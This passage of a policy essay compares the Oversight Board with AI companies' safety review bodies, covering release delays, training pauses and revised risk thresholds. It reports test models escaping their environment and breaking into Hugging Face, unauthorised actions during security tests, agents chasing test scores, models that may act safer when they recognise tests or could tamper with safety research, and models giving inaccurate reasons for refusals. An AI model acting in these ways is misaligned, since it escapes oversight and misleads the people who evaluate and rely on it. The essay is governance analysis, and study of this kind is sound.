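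It is unclear how much safety had to do with Altman's dismissal. heise's *OpenAI founds independent body* links it to complaints about safety at the company. Lawyers hired by the new board concluded in 2024 that the previous directors had lost trust in him and had not acted out of concern about product safety or the pace of development. Helen Toner, one of the directors who left, later said that the board had learned of ChatGPT's release from Twitter. If so, the directors could not have reviewed the release beforehand, although they had the power to stop it.

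OpenAI's dismissal of Sam Altman did very well on the counterfactual and stakes tests but failed the reversal test completely. No court overruled the directors, who gave way because the company could not function without its staff or Microsoft's money and computers. The Oversight Board is in almost the opposite position. It has little legal power, but Meta reliably complies with its decisions on posts. OpenAI's employees might not have revolted over a smaller decision, though, such as delaying one model by a few weeks.

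### The Safety and Security Committee

OpenAI's board formed a Safety and Security Committee in 2024. Altman was a member until that September, when the board gave the committee the power to delay a release. Its chair is Zico Kolter, a computer scientist at Carnegie Mellon University. The other members were Adam D'Angelo, the only director who had voted to dismiss Altman and kept his seat; Nicole Seligman, a lawyer who had worked at Sony; and Paul Nakasone, a retired general. The news site heise doubted that the committee could be independent, because all four were also OpenAI directors.

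The committee became more important in October 2025, when OpenAI turned its commercial arm into a public benefit corporation, a for-profit company with a stated public purpose. The nonprofit kept control through a special class of shares. The attorneys general of California and Delaware, who supervise the nonprofit, agreed not to object in return for written commitments. The California Attorney General's *Memorandum of Understanding* (2025) contains these terms:

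- The committee belongs to the nonprofit, and a contract gives it an "effective approval right" over the company's actions on safety and security.
- It can require safeguards or halt a release, even when OpenAI's own risk thresholds would permit the release.
- Its chair cannot be a director of the company but can attend all of that board's meetings and receives the same information.
- When the company's directors decide safety matters, they may consider only the mission and not the financial interests of shareholders.

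The Oversight Board has no equivalent of the second power, since it can only advise Meta on its rules. The committee is also harder to abolish. The memorandum ends only if both sides agree, and a San Francisco court would hear any dispute about it. However, the nonprofit can change the committee's authority without the attorney general's consent, as long as it gives advance notice.

Not For Private Gain (2026), a coalition that criticised the restructuring, assessed how well OpenAI had kept its commitments by September 2026. Kolter was still the only director who sat on the nonprofit's board but not the company's, although the Delaware Department of Justice had required a second within a year (*AG Jennings completes review of OpenAI recapitalization*, 2025). With under two months left, OpenAI had instead appointed two people to both boards, each of whom ran a company that was a significant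 OpenAI customer. The coalition also found no public evidence that the committee had its own staff. Its members are part-time directors, so they may depend on the people they oversee to know what to look at. The nonprofit also owns shares worth close to $200 billion, so it has a large financial interest in the company's success.

### Two formal delays

In November 2025, O'Brien asked Kolter whether the committee had ever halted a release or required changes to one (*The professor leading OpenAI's safety panel*, 2025). Kolter declined to answer because the committee's proceedings are confidential. He later had to testify in OpenAI co-founder Elon Musk's lawsuit against the company, where he said that the committee had "formally requested a delay" twice, that its requests for information had held up a model on many other occasions, and that nobody had pushed back.

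This is the clearest recorded use of a review body's power over AI releases, and it concerns launch timing, which matters far more to a company than a single post. But the public does not know which models Kolter meant, how long the delays lasted or what the committee wanted fixed. Management may have had its own doubts about both models, in which case the committee changed little. The lack of pushback could mean OpenAI respects the committee, or that the committee has only asked for delays that did the company little harm.

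### What happens before the committee sees a model

OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* is the company's own set of rules on which capabilities require which safeguards. Under it, a group of internal leaders called the Safety Advisory Group recommends safeguards for a model, OpenAI's leadership approves or rejects the recommendation, and the committee oversees those decisions. The first version came out in December 2023, a month after the directors tried to remove Altman. The blog post *On OpenAI's Preparedness Framework* quotes OpenAI's promise in that version to send the group's reports to leadership and the board at the same time, so directors would not have to rely on the chief executive to pass on bad news.

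In May 2026, OpenAI published a second document, the *Frontier Governance Framework*, to meet legal requirements in California and the EU. It requires staff to write down why they consider a model's remaining risk acceptable and what could make that reasoning fail. OpenAI "may" consult outside experts, and it presents major changes to the framework to the committee "for oversight". Not For Private Gain points out that OpenAI faces penalties under Californian law if it breaks this framework, the weaker of the two documents. Only the Preparedness Framework includes the promise to stop development when a model reaches the most dangerous level of capability.

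Outsiders have occasionally reviewed a model before its release. Before OpenAI released gpt-oss, a set of models that anyone can download and modify, its staff tried to train the models to be dangerous, then invited outside assessors to criticise the method and results over several weeks. OpenAI adopted some of the assessors' recommendations, rejected others and published both lists. This resembles how Meta responds to the Oversight Board's advice, except that OpenAI picked the assessors and decided what they would look at.

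In September 2026 OpenAI proposed going further. Its paper *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training* argues that developers should have to produce structured safety documents before continuing any frontier run of reinforcement learning, in which a model learns by trial and error. Ideally, these documents would be safety cases, which are evidence-based arguments that a system is safe enough, like those used in aviation and nuclear power. OpenAI called this ideal an "aspirational north star".

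By November OpenAI had written part of the idea into its rules. Under *Managing frontier AI risk*, a model must pass one review before staff can use it and another before customers can. The first review is useful because a model can do damage before anyone outside the company has access to it. OpenAI runs these checks itself, including a central system that can stop a model's output within 35 seconds of an order to halt.

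### Who paused training in 2026

In July 2026 OpenAI disclosed that models it was testing had escaped their isolated environment and broken into Hugging Face, a platform where developers share AI models. According to Not For Private Gain, OpenAI staff had linked suspicious activity to the test on 27 June but advised that they did not need to stop it. It is not known whether anyone told the committee. OpenAI later said the committee would oversee the investigation.

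On 7 August, Axios reported in *OpenAI slows release of Astra model citing cyber capabilities* (2026) that OpenAI could not rule out "critical" hacking abilities in Astra, an unreleased model that had played no part in the breach. On 18 August, OpenAI announced that it had paused parts of its training for two weeks. Its largest planned reinforcement learning runs were still on hold then, and it restarted the biggest on 28 August. *OpenAI says it paused AI training for two weeks* (Forlini, 2026) noted that OpenAI had never before paused development over safety, and that it had committed in its Preparedness Framework to do so at the critical level.

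OpenAI paused training and testing of its most capable models again from 20 September to 1 October, after a research model gained limited access to the internet. During that pause it held back a new model version, GPT-6.1 Astra. Beaumont (2026), in *OpenAI delays latest model over security concerns*, reported that OpenAI's own researchers had raised the security concerns. Saachi Jain, the head of safety systems, said the model "didn't quite meet the bar". The model had become more persistent at completing tasks, and OpenAI had to weigh that against unauthorised behaviour.

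OpenAI's executives probably made all three decisions, because the framework lets them decide unless the committee intervenes. The public statements support this but do not prove it. In August Altman wrote that "we always said we would take action", and Jakub Pachocki, the chief scientist, briefed reporters. Neither Forlini nor Axios' *OpenAI blinks first in AI safety standoff* (2026) mentions the committee in connection with the pause. Jain spoke for the company about GPT-6.1 Astra. It is unclear who ordered the September pause.

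The pauses do well on the stakes test. The new safeguards added an average of 20% to the computing cost of parts of training, and OpenAI was reportedly preparing to sell shares to the public. The pauses do less well on reversal, because executives who can pause training can also restart it when they choose. Steven Adler, a former OpenAI employee, said in *Anthropic pauses some AI training following rogue agent hacks* (Nolan, 2026) that the industry needed "predictable, verifiable pacing" instead of ad hoc decisions. One of the August rules limits executives' discretion by requiring staff to stop a run if they cannot show within 30 minutes that an alert about a model is a false alarm.

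OpenAI's employees may have influenced the pauses more than its directors did. Andrew Freedman, who runs the AI safety nonprofit Fathom, told Axios that more researchers would have left without a pause, and several senior safety staff had already gone. The fear of losing staff may have made OpenAI's executives more cautious in 2026. Employees had already forced the company's directors to back down in 2023, and in July more than 1,100 employees of leading AI companies had signed a public letter asking the US government to help build a way of slowing development. But employees are not a dependable substitute for a review body, because they can want a delay one year and a launch the next, and their pay often includes shares in the company.

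### Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust

Anthropic, the developer of the Claude models, set up its Long-Term Benefit Trust in 2023. The trustees have no financial stake in the company but hold a special class of shares that lets them elect some of its directors. Yoshino and Lemos (2026), in *What AI Companies Can Learn from the Oversight Board*, report that directors chosen by the Trust now hold a majority of the board. The trustees can therefore choose most of the directors, who can dismiss the chief executive, and no one outside Meta has comparable power over Zuckerberg.

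However, the trustees do not vote on releases. Under the versions of Anthropic's safety framework in force in 2024 and 2025, the chief executive and a designated officer decided whether a model had adequate safeguards and then informed the board and the Trust. A trustee who thought a model was unsafe could complain to the directors or help replace them later, but neither would be likely to stop a launch planned for the following week.

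Anthropic has not published the trust agreement. Yoshino and Lemos, who are members of the Oversight Board and naturally favour its more public way of working, say the Trust operates in "near-total opacity". They also criticise the trustees' one-year terms. Short terms are most dangerous when the company decides on renewal, but Anthropic has said that the trustees elect their own successors. If the agreement works that way, the company cannot remove a difficult trustee by waiting a year.

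The shareholders' power to override the Trust is a greater weakness. Anthropic has described this as a failsafe that lets a large enough majority of shareholders change the arrangement without the trustees' consent, but outsiders do not know how large that majority must be. If it were 75%, and the founders, staff and a few big investors together held 80% of the votes, the trustees could defy any one investor but not the whole group. In September 2026 Nolan reported that Anthropic, like OpenAI, was preparing for a public share sale, which would change who held the votes.

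The Trust is not known to have delayed a model, and its views on Anthropic's most disputed decisions of 2026 are not public. In February the company dropped from its safety framework the commitment not to train or deploy models until it had adequate safeguards. Just Security quotes the chief scientist as explaining that unilateral commitments no longer made sense "if competitors are blazing ahead". The trustees may have opposed the change, accepted it or helped to write it.

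In mid-August Anthropic said that it would not have to pause work on its most capable models if it followed the safeguards in its latest risk report. About two weeks later it disclosed that it had paused training of unreleased models for several weeks. It paused because of two incidents in which its models had taken unauthorised actions during security tests. Nolan's account does not mention the Trust or identify who decided to pause.

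### Google DeepMind, Microsoft, Meta and xAI

Google DeepMind relies on councils of its own senior staff. Its Responsibility and Safety Council reviews projects against the company's AI principles, and its AGI Safety Council deals with extreme risks from more powerful systems. Under its early 2025 safety framework, a model that reaches a dangerous level of capability can go on general release only after an internal governance body accepts a safety case for it. Google DeepMind wrote safety cases into its release rules well before OpenAI did. But Google chooses the people who judge them, and there is no public record of a council blocking or delaying a model.

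At Microsoft, senior executives or their delegates decide whether to release a frontier model. Microsoft also once shared a Deployment Safety Board with OpenAI, which was partly a competitor. As OpenAI described it in 2023, the board had to approve either company's decision to deploy a model above a certain level of capability. Its first case was GPT-4. One company could in principle have blocked the other's launch, which is closer to outside review than anything the companies do alone. In 2024, though, Microsoft confirmed a former OpenAI employee's account that it had tested an early version of GPT-4 in Bing in India without the board's approval.

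Meta's 2025 framework for its most capable models leaves release decisions to senior leaders after an internal review. The Oversight Board can rule on AI-generated posts, such as the councillor's faked video, but not on the release of the models used to make them. xAI, Musk's AI company, discloses less about who decides. *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies*, a comparison by METR, a nonprofit that tests AI models, finds that xAI's policy relies heavily on numerical benchmarks. Even when a benchmark score shows that a model has crossed a threshold, someone has to decide how to respond. METR also lists accountability among the elements that the policies share, but describes it as an intention to set up internal or external oversight.

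The table compares the four arrangements.

| | OpenAI's Safety and Security Committee | Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust | Google DeepMind's councils | Executives at Meta, Microsoft and xAI |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Appointment | Nonprofit's directors, from among themselves | Trustees elect their successors | Google | The company |
| Permanence | Protected by an agreement with California, but its powers can change after notice | One-year terms; shareholders can override the Trust | The company can change them | The company can change them |
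| Binding force | Can halt a release | Elects most directors; no known power over a particular release | Can withhold internal approval | Make the decision themselves |
| Scope | Safety and security in development and release | Membership of the board | Models that reach set levels of capability | Models that each company's framework covers |
| Published reasons | None | None | None | None from a separate reviewer |
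| Known use | Two formal requests for delay, details unpublished | Has elected directors; no delay on record | No delay or veto on record | No delay or veto by a separate reviewer on record |

### Why none of these is quasi-judicial

The bodies in the table oversee or advise a company, but they do not hear disputes. The parents of a California teenager sued OpenAI in 2025 after he had long conversations with ChatGPT and killed himself. Kolter told O'Brien that his committee's work covers the effects of AI on people's mental health, but the parents had no procedure for asking it to review the chatbot. Hugging Face reported the break-in to the police but could not ask the committee to rule on whether OpenAI had tested its models recklessly. The Oversight Board, despite its limits, took a case from a Facebook user who objected to a video of someone else.

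Nobody argues against the company before the committee either. The committee gets its information mostly from OpenAI, whereas an Oversight Board panel also hears from the user and the public. An employee or an outside expert may persuade a director in private that a model is unsafe, but the director does not have to answer them.

Reasoned rulings are also missing. No reviewer has published its reasons why a model should or should not be released. Companies publish long reports on their new models, called system cards, which describe the tests they ran and the safeguards they chose. These can be detailed and frank, but the company writes them to explain its own decision. When OpenAI held back GPT-6.1 Astra, Fazl Barez of the University of Oxford welcomed the decision but said in the Science Media Centre's *expert reaction to news that Open AI has halted roll out* that "we need a way to determine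 how these decisions were made". He also called for independent oversight.

Kolter's committee has reasons for secrecy, because describing a flaw in an unreleased model could help people exploit it. This argument is weaker once OpenAI has fixed the flaw or abandoned the model. Even a page on each of the two delays, published a few months later, would let outsiders see what worried the committee and what OpenAI changed.

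For now, the closest thing to an outside finding is a review conducted after an incident. OpenAI and Anthropic both asked METR to examine their 2026 security failures, and OpenAI also asked Redwood Research, another AI safety group. Redwood concluded that OpenAI's agents had been trying to get a high score on their test, not pursuing a longer-term scheme. Both groups worked at the companies' invitation, and neither could stop a release.

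## Whether a model release can be judged like a case

METR and Redwood cannot stop a release. An outside panel that could, and that worked like the Oversight Board, would need someone to bring the case, a defined decision to review, a standard to judge it by, a record of evidence, enough time, and a remedy that works.

The table compares the ruling on the councillor's faked video with Anthropic's November 2026 decision to release its model Claude Mythos 5.2.

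| | The councillor's video | Claude Mythos 5.2 |
|---|---|---|
| Complainant | A user who had reported the post | No outsider had a right to complain |
| Decision | Whether one video stays up | Who gets the model, and with which safeguards |
| Standard | Meta's rules and human rights norms | Anthropic's voluntary safety framework |
| Evidence | The video and Meta's reasons | Technical tests, many of them Anthropic's own |
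| Time | 119 days from announcement to ruling | 47 days from an outside tester's findings to launch |
| Remedy | Take the video down | Delay, restrict or withdraw the model |

### Who complains, and about what

The Board heard the councillor's case because someone who had seen the video objected to it. People outside an AI company cannot object to an unreleased model in the same way, because they don't know what it can do. Courts sometimes block an act before it happens, but somebody has to show the judge why it is dangerous, and before a launch the company holds most of the evidence.

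Employees are therefore the most likely complainants. Under the July version of Anthropic's safety framework, the *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), staff can report suspected breaches anonymously, and the company promises to protect them from retaliation. Since April, the trustees of Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust have also been able to demand an outside review of the company's risk assessments. Neither process produces a ruling that Anthropic must follow.

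The decision under review is also harder to define for a model release than for a post, which is either up or down, perhaps with a label. Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (2026) explains that the two names refer to the same underlying model. Anyone can use Fable, which has strong safeguards against misuse in biology and cybersecurity. Organisations working in those fields can apply for Mythos, which has looser safeguards. A panel would have to judge the model, its safeguards and its customers together. Anthropic could then loosen the safeguards or admit more customers a week later, so the ruling might no longer fit the release.

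Staff also get a model before the public does, and for some dangers this internal release matters more than the public one. Anthropic's policy covers the risk that an AI system with goals its developers did not intend could sabotage their work. Anthropic expects this risk to arise mainly inside AI companies at first, where a model could interfere with the training of its successors or with the evidence about their safety. But Anthropic promises to publish an analysis of a riskier internal model only within 30 days of determining that it is one. Staff may have been using the model for weeks by then, so a panel that waited for the public launch would come too late.

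### A standard that the company can rewrite

Anthropic published the first version of its framework in September 2023, and OpenAI and Google DeepMind adopted similar ones within months. Anthropic based its framework on if-then commitments, such as adding stricter safeguards if a model could help people make biological weapons. According to GovAI's *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, Anthropic committed to pausing development and deployment if it could not put adequate safeguards in place in time. Anthropic still promised in its *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2025) not to train or deploy models capable of catastrophic harm without measures that kept the risk acceptable. A panel could have applied that rule much as the Board applies Meta's, finding a breach if a model had crossed a threshold and Anthropic released it without the safeguards.

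The February 2026 version of Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) separates what the company plans to do from what it thinks the whole industry should do. Many of the strictest safeguards are now industry recommendations, and Anthropic says it "cannot commit to following them unilaterally". It still promises to delay a highly capable model if Anthropic is clearly ahead of every competitor, or if all its competitors with such models have strong safety measures that it has not yet matched. Otherwise, as before, the chief executive and a designated officer decide whether the risk is acceptable. The directors and the Trust must also approve the risk assessment if the argument for going ahead relies heavily on rivals being dangerous too.

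Anthropic's main reason was that if a careful company paused alone, the least careful developers could set the pace. In its announcement, Anthropic (2026) added that the thresholds had proved "far more ambiguous" than it expected. Its models passed most quick biology tests, so it could no longer argue confidently that the risk was low, but passing did not show that the risk was high. Laboratory studies might have settled the question, but they took so long that stronger models were available before they ended. Governments had also moved slowly, and one company might not be able to achieve some of the safeguards Anthropic had planned for later models. Anthropic could have technically kept its promise by defining those safeguards loosely, but it thought that would defeat the purpose.

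In a Just Security article on AI accountability, an Oversight Board member accused Anthropic of having "quietly gutted the central safeguard". "Quietly" is unfair, because Anthropic published its reasons on the day the change took effect. The rest of the charge is largely right, because Anthropic dropped the promise that a panel could most easily have enforced. It also changed the rule before reaching the levels at which obeying it would have been hardest. Legislatures can also repeal laws before they take effect, but Anthropic, unlike most legislatures, would itself have been the party judged under the rule.

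Yoshino and Lemos argue that oversight needs standards that a company cannot change out of "day-to-day convenience". They would accept rules that the company wrote itself, provided it had committed to them in advance. Anthropic's directors have to approve changes to the policy, so the February revision was hardly a matter of daily convenience. But competition was one of the reasons for it, and such a commitment is of no use unless the company keeps it under competitive pressure.

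Anthropic issued four more versions by July, and Anthropic (2026) still listed the July text as current in early December. Some changes strengthened outside scrutiny. In April, for example, the Trust gained the power to approve Anthropic's choice of external reviewers. A change in May is harder to assess. It rewrote the threshold for novel chemical and biological weapons, which Anthropic's reports on its models call CB-2:

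- In February, a model crossed the threshold if it could "significantly help" groups such as expert-backed teams with moderate resources to make weapons far more destructive than COVID-19.
- Since May, a model crosses it if a well-funded team could use it in place of one of the world's few leading specialists, from designing a weapon to spreading it. The harm need only be comparable to COVID-19.

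The new threshold sets a lower bar for harm but a higher one for capability. In June Anthropic judged Mythos 5 to be below CB-2, but added that without safeguards the model "can significantly uplift well-resourced threat actors". That comes close to the February wording, although Anthropic did not say how destructive the resulting weapons could be. A panel would have had to decide which version applied. It might also have had to ask whether Anthropic changed the threshold to describe the danger better, as the company said, or because a model was about to cross it.

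### The biology finding on Mythos 5.2

In November Anthropic decided that Mythos 5.2 had not crossed CB-2 either. It treats its recent models as having reached the lower threshold, CB-1, which it describes as meaningfully helping someone with a basic technical background make a known weapon.

*Fable and Mythos 5.2* (Mowshowitz, 2026) quotes the evidence Anthropic published. Teams used the model on two scenarios, one about viruses that infect bacteria and one about rare earths. Of the 32 participants, 27 said they could not have finished within 16 hours without it. Graders estimated that reproducing the teams' work without the model would take 15 working days, compared with 8.4 days for work done with Claude Opus 5.5, which Anthropic had released seven weeks earlier. However, no report had ever scored more than 3 out of 10 for feasibility. The model cited research that was only superficially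 relevant and overrated the novelty of small changes to existing work.

On this evidence, a panel would probably have upheld Anthropic's finding. Speeding up a team is different from replacing its best specialist, and the graders considered the plans barely feasible, which suggests that the team would still need one. The finding is also consistent with earlier ones. Anthropic had ruled out CB-2 for Opus 5.5 because that model kept several weaknesses the company had considered disqualifying in Mythos 5.1 (*System Card*, 2026).

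Mowshowitz, a commentator who reviews such documents, agreed with the finding but called judgments like it "a function of vibes". In his account, Anthropic gathers a lot of data, sees the numbers rise a little and then decides whether they are high enough. He wanted to know what number would have crossed the threshold. He also doubted that the method would catch a sudden leap in ability before it happened.

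Adjudication is possible even with a vague threshold. Courts apply standards such as "reasonable care" that set no number, partly because they can compare each case with many earlier ones. A panel could build similar precedents if it published its reasons, and it could require Anthropic to state *before* testing which results would change the company's mind. Mowshowitz's question would then have an answer that Anthropic could not change after testing.

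Checking the evidence would still be slow. MCNAIR's *Review of the CB risk determination in the Claude Mythos 5.1*, an outside assessment of the public evidence on an earlier model, stresses that the finding depended heavily on tests that need many human participants. The latest automated CB-2 test the reviewers knew of was from May. A panel could not rerun trials with expert teams in a few days, so it would have to trust the company's results or wait for its own.

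Overruling Anthropic on the threshold might also have changed little. Under the July policy, when a model crosses CB-2, the company commits to extending its existing protections to more uses, studying the worst threats and advising policymakers. Stronger security against theft of the model is only a recommendation for the industry. *Do AI biorisk thresholds need intermediate warning levels* points out that Anthropic had already added protections against both known and novel weapons when it released Mythos 5, although it judged that the model had crossed only the lower threshold. Under the 2025 policy, the same ruling could have stopped the release if the required safeguards were missing.

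Mowshowitz disagreed more sharply with a second finding, that Mythos 5.2 had not crossed the threshold for speeding up AI research. Under the policy, crossing it requires AI to be a plausible cause of a doubling in the rate of progress, meaning two years' normal progress in one year. If developers normally achieve a ninefold gain each year, the threshold is an 81-fold gain in one year (9 × 9). METR had just estimated that AI was speeding up research inside Anthropic by a factor of about 1.9, and possibly up to 3.

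Anthropic called its assessment of the model "uncertain". Zinner (2026) reports in *Derived from Lagging Indicators* that the next day Anthropic told investors it had met the threshold, based on the future models it expected and its overall rate of progress. Zinner notes that the two statements can both be true, because the first concerns a single model and the second concerns where the company is heading. Anthropic had also rewritten this threshold in July, so its willingness to say it had met the threshold is evidence that it does not revise thresholds simply to stay below them. But a panel with power only over individual releases could have upheld the launch of Mythos 5.2 without ever considering the more important finding, that the company had met the threshold.

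### Tests that the model recognises

Unlike a post, which stays the same under review, an AI model may behave differently when it recognises a test. Suppose a tester gives an older and a newer model the same opportunity to attack a software project. The newer model attacks less often, but its output also states more often that it is being tested.

The newer model may have better judgment, or it may behave better only when it suspects it is being tested. The attack rate alone cannot show which is true. Asking the model would not settle it either, because a model that suspects a test may give the answer it expects the tester to want.

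Anthropic acknowledges in its policy that it cannot make guarantees about a technology that may increasingly be able to "detect and manipulate testing". Its *Risk Report* (2026), published in August, lists among its limitations that models may recognise tests more often than the company believes. A panel could ask for records of ordinary use, where a model has less reason to suspect a test. But before a public launch, those records come mostly from the company's own staff, so the best evidence about whether a model is safe to release would exist only after the company had released it internally.

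AI may also help write the record. Anthropic warns in its policy that AI systems could come to do much of the research behind risk assessments, and that a model capable of deception could tamper with that research. The August report includes Claude's review of the risk assessment. This review may catch mistakes that people miss, but a panel could hardly treat it as independent evidence about Claude.

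### What a panel could see and publish

The Board can describe a disputed post and explain its ruling without making the post much more dangerous. A full ruling on a model's ability to help with weapons might teach readers something harmful, or reveal trade secrets. Anthropic publishes redacted risk reports and discloses where it made cuts, usually giving only a general reason. Until July it promised the full text to all staff with regular clearance, but it now promises only that at least 200 employees will get it.

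Anthropic's policy provides for external reviewers with no financial interest in the company to read nearly all of a report. They get 30 days to comment and may publish any criticism that does not reveal confidential information. But Anthropic has to arrange such a review only if the Trust requests one, or if the report covers a model past the AI research threshold and the redactions would prevent readers from judging the risk. The reviewers can publicly disagree with a release but cannot prevent it.

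Outside testers have had less access in earlier tests. METR (2026) assessed Mythos 5.2's research abilities without payment, using ordinary access to the model and some information from Anthropic. It found a substantial improvement over Fable 5.1 on tasks with checkable answers, but thought the model was unlikely to be able to fully automate AI research. METR drafted the summary, Anthropic could review and edit it, and METR approved the final text. Meta cannot edit the Board's rulings this way. Courts handle secrets by holding closed hearings and publishing judgments with passages removed, and a release panel could do the same. The panel would need a good reputation for the public to trust it about the parts it left out.

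### Time and reversal

A panel working at the Board's usual speed would fall behind model releases. Anthropic released Opus 5.5 on 22 September and Mythos 5.2 on 9 November, 48 days later. The Board allows itself 90 days for a standard case, so a panel that started reviewing Opus 5.5 on its release day could still have been deliberating when Mythos 5.2 was released.

A faster review looks possible, though. METR's findings on Mythos 5.2 date from 23 September, 47 days before the launch. A panel that began that day and took 30 days, the Board's limit for expedited cases, would have finished 17 days before the launch. But it would have judged an early version of the model and would have needed to check whether later changes affected the result.

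Late rulings do more damage when nobody can reverse the decision under review. Meta can restore a deleted post, even if the public has lost interest by then. A company that runs a model on its own computers can withdraw the model, but not what people have already learned from it. If a company publishes a model's weights (the numbers that determine how it behaves), anyone can copy them, remove the safeguards and keep using the model. No later ruling can recall those copies, or copies of stolen weights.

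A release panel would therefore have to rule before the release, whereas the Board normally rules on decisions that Meta has already carried out. A Just Security article argues that a body that responds only to individual cases after harm is "structurally too slow for AI". That seems clearly right for published weights. If the company still controls the model, a late ruling can limit the harm but not undo it.

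### What a delay costs

If, for illustration, an AI company takes in $10 billion in a quarter and a new model would add a tenth to that, the extra $1 billion comes to about $10.9 million a day over 92 days. A 60-day delay would therefore cost about $650 million. Restoring a post costs Meta almost nothing, and even the generous estimate of $6,000 for removing a video with 600,000 views is less than a hundred-thousandth of the cost of the delay.

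The estimate depends heavily on the assumption that the new model would add a tenth to revenue. If it added only 2%, the same delay would cost about $130 million. Some customers would buy later, and the company would save some computing costs, but a rival that launched during the delay could take customers for good.

If delays cost anything like these sums, Meta's record of obeying the Board on single posts is very weak evidence of whether an AI company would obey a panel on releases. Suppose that abandoning the panel would cost the company $150 million in goodwill, the figure used earlier to illustrate Meta's choice about the Board. A delay of about 14 days would cost it the same amount, so if the delay were any longer, it would do better financially to break its promise. A voluntary promise might therefore hold for short delays, or when executives already had doubts about the model, but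 fail in the disputes where a panel was most needed.

Companies do sometimes accept such costs. Eadicicco (2026), in *Anthropic is pausing the release of advanced AI models to improve safety*, reported on 30 November that Anthropic had paused the general release of new advanced models so that its safety and security measures could keep up. This is good evidence that commercial pressure does not always determine when models are released. In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, 2026), Anthropic's chief executive wrote that the risk of losing control of a model depends partly on whether developers are "willing (or required)" to hold it back. Anthropic's choice to pause shows that it is sometimes willing, but no outside panel is known to have required a company to wait when its executives were ready to launch.

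## What credible review of AI companies would need

Several people proposed an outside panel for AI companies in 2026, and some of the most specific proposals came from members of the Oversight Board. They know this work better than almost anyone, but they also have an interest in getting more of it, because Meta might stop funding the Board after 2028 and AI companies would be natural new clients. That interest is a good reason to check their proposals against what happened at Meta, but not to dismiss them.

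### What Board members propose

Yoshino and Lemos would give a review body money that the company cannot take back. Its members would come from around the world, serve fixed, staggered terms, and could be removed only for cause. They would publish reasoned decisions on specific matters. The company would have to obey those decisions and reply publicly to the body's non-binding advice.

The Oversight Board already meets most of these conditions, including the one on funding. Its trust is irrevocable, but Meta can let the trust run out of money, so an AI company could meet the funding condition and still close its panel a few years later. An endowment that paid for the panel out of its returns would be safer. If a panel cost $30 million a year, about what Meta promised the Board, and the endowment earned 4% after inflation, the endowment would need to be $750 million ($30 million ÷ 0.04). That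 is 7.5% of one quarter's revenue for a company that takes in $10 billion a quarter.

A founding member of the Board, writing in Just Security, goes further on two points where the Board is weak. The member wants reviewers to have the power and staff to give guidance before harm occurs, instead of waiting for a case, and wants the whole industry to pay into a fund for them, similar to the universal service funds that helped extend internet access. No single company could then cut off the reviewers' funding, but making every company pay would probably require a law.

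In January 2026, Anthropic published a document of about 80 pages, which it calls Claude's constitution, describing the values it wants its model to have. Suzanne Nossel, in *Claude’s Constitution Needs a Bill of Rights and Oversight*, objects that it gives users no rights and no way to complain. She wants users to get an explanation when Claude's decisions materially affect them, and a way to contest harmful answers or unexplained refusals. She also wants independent experts to review how Anthropic settles conflicts between its aims, such as being helpful and being safe. Yuval Shany (2026), in *In Claude We Trust?*, also questions the document from a human rights perspective. He asks what the absence of explicitly named rights could mean in surveillance or war.

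Nossel's idea is the closest of these to what the Board already does. A dispute over a refused answer, like a dispute over a post, has a complainant, a short record and a remedy that is easy for the company to carry out. For the same reasons, the panel would put little pressure on the company. It would also face far more complaints than it could hear, and it would have to judge patterns of answers instead of single ones, because a model can answer the same question differently each time.

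In their 2023 paper *How to Design an AI Ethics Board*, Jonas Schuett, Anka Reuel and Alexis Carlier set out what anyone creating such a board has to decide, including what it is responsible for, what legal form it takes, who sits on it, how it makes decisions, whether those decisions are binding, and what resources it gets. The Board members discuss membership and decisions in detail but leave the legal form open, although it determines who can close the body and who can make the company obey it.

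### The Board's test of ten models

In July 2026 the Board applied its own methods to AI companies without asking them. Its *Are LLMs Stifling Political Speech?* (2026) tested ten language models, the kind of AI behind chatbots, with requests to criticise governments and leaders. The models came from Anthropic, DeepSeek, Google, Meta, OpenAI and xAI.

The researchers chose five places that actively enforce laws against criticising the authorities (Cambodia, China, Saudi Arabia, Thailand and Turkey) and five that do not (Chile, Japan, Taiwan, the UK and the US). They wrote seven requests, including one for a protest flyer and one for a satirical limerick, and aimed each at four targets in every place, such as a named leader or the government as a whole. They sent each version five times to each of 10 models, making 14,000 attempts, of which 13,524 produced a usable response. All the requests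 were in English and came from an Australian internet address, so none of the restrictive laws applied to the user.

| Type of request | Refused, places without enforced laws | Refused, places with enforced laws |
|---|---|---|
| Critical flyer or limerick | 14% | 34% |
| Yes-or-no political opinion | 41% | 41% |
| Satire or argument endorsing violence | 94% | 92% |

The models were more than twice as likely to refuse a flyer or limerick about a government that punishes criticism. Some also gave inaccurate reasons for refusing. Claude Sonnet 4.5 refused all five requests for a flyer against Xi Jinping and once said it could not make one about "any other political leader" either, but it produced all five flyers against Donald Trump. Carozza told Engadget, in *The Oversight Board says leading AI models might be restricting free expression*, that this looked like "extended censorship by proxy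 that goes across borders".

The Board acknowledges that the study can't show that the laws cause the refusals. Taiwan has robust protection for free speech, yet it had the fifth-highest refusal rate of the ten, above one of the restrictive countries. Models may refuse more often on subjects that are treated as sensitive in their training material. Refusal rates also differed greatly between models. Gemini 3 Flash and Grok 4 Fast refused none of the requests for flyers and limericks, while Meta's Llama 4 Maverick refused none about the freer places and 30% about the others. Meta funds the Board but had no role in the research, and the Board published the result for Meta's model.

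The researchers used the models directly, without the instructions that companies add to their own chatbots, and turned off the cloud providers' optional safety filters. An ordinary user might therefore see more or fewer refusals. The results also aged quickly. They ran the requests in March and published in July, when the version of Claude Opus they had tested was almost a year old.

The report also contains an error that the companies could have caught. According to its text, Gemini 3 Flash never refused a flyer or limerick, but in a table it refuses 25% of those about Taiwan. The table would match the text if the labels on the Google and DeepSeek rows were swapped, and the two OpenAI rows appear to have the same problem. The error does not affect the main finding, and the Board had commissioned an outside review. But a panel that made a similar mistake about a release could hold back the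 wrong company's model. It would need to let companies challenge the facts in its draft findings, but not edit the conclusions.

The study shows that reviewers can learn something useful without a company's cooperation, at least about models that are already on sale. It also shows the limits of the Board's expertise. Human rights lawyers are well qualified to judge whether a refusal restricts speech, but that expertise is little help in judging whether a model could replace a leading weapons specialist. As Engadget noted, the Board also has no formal way to influence the companies whose models it tested.

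### Why the Board cannot simply take new clients

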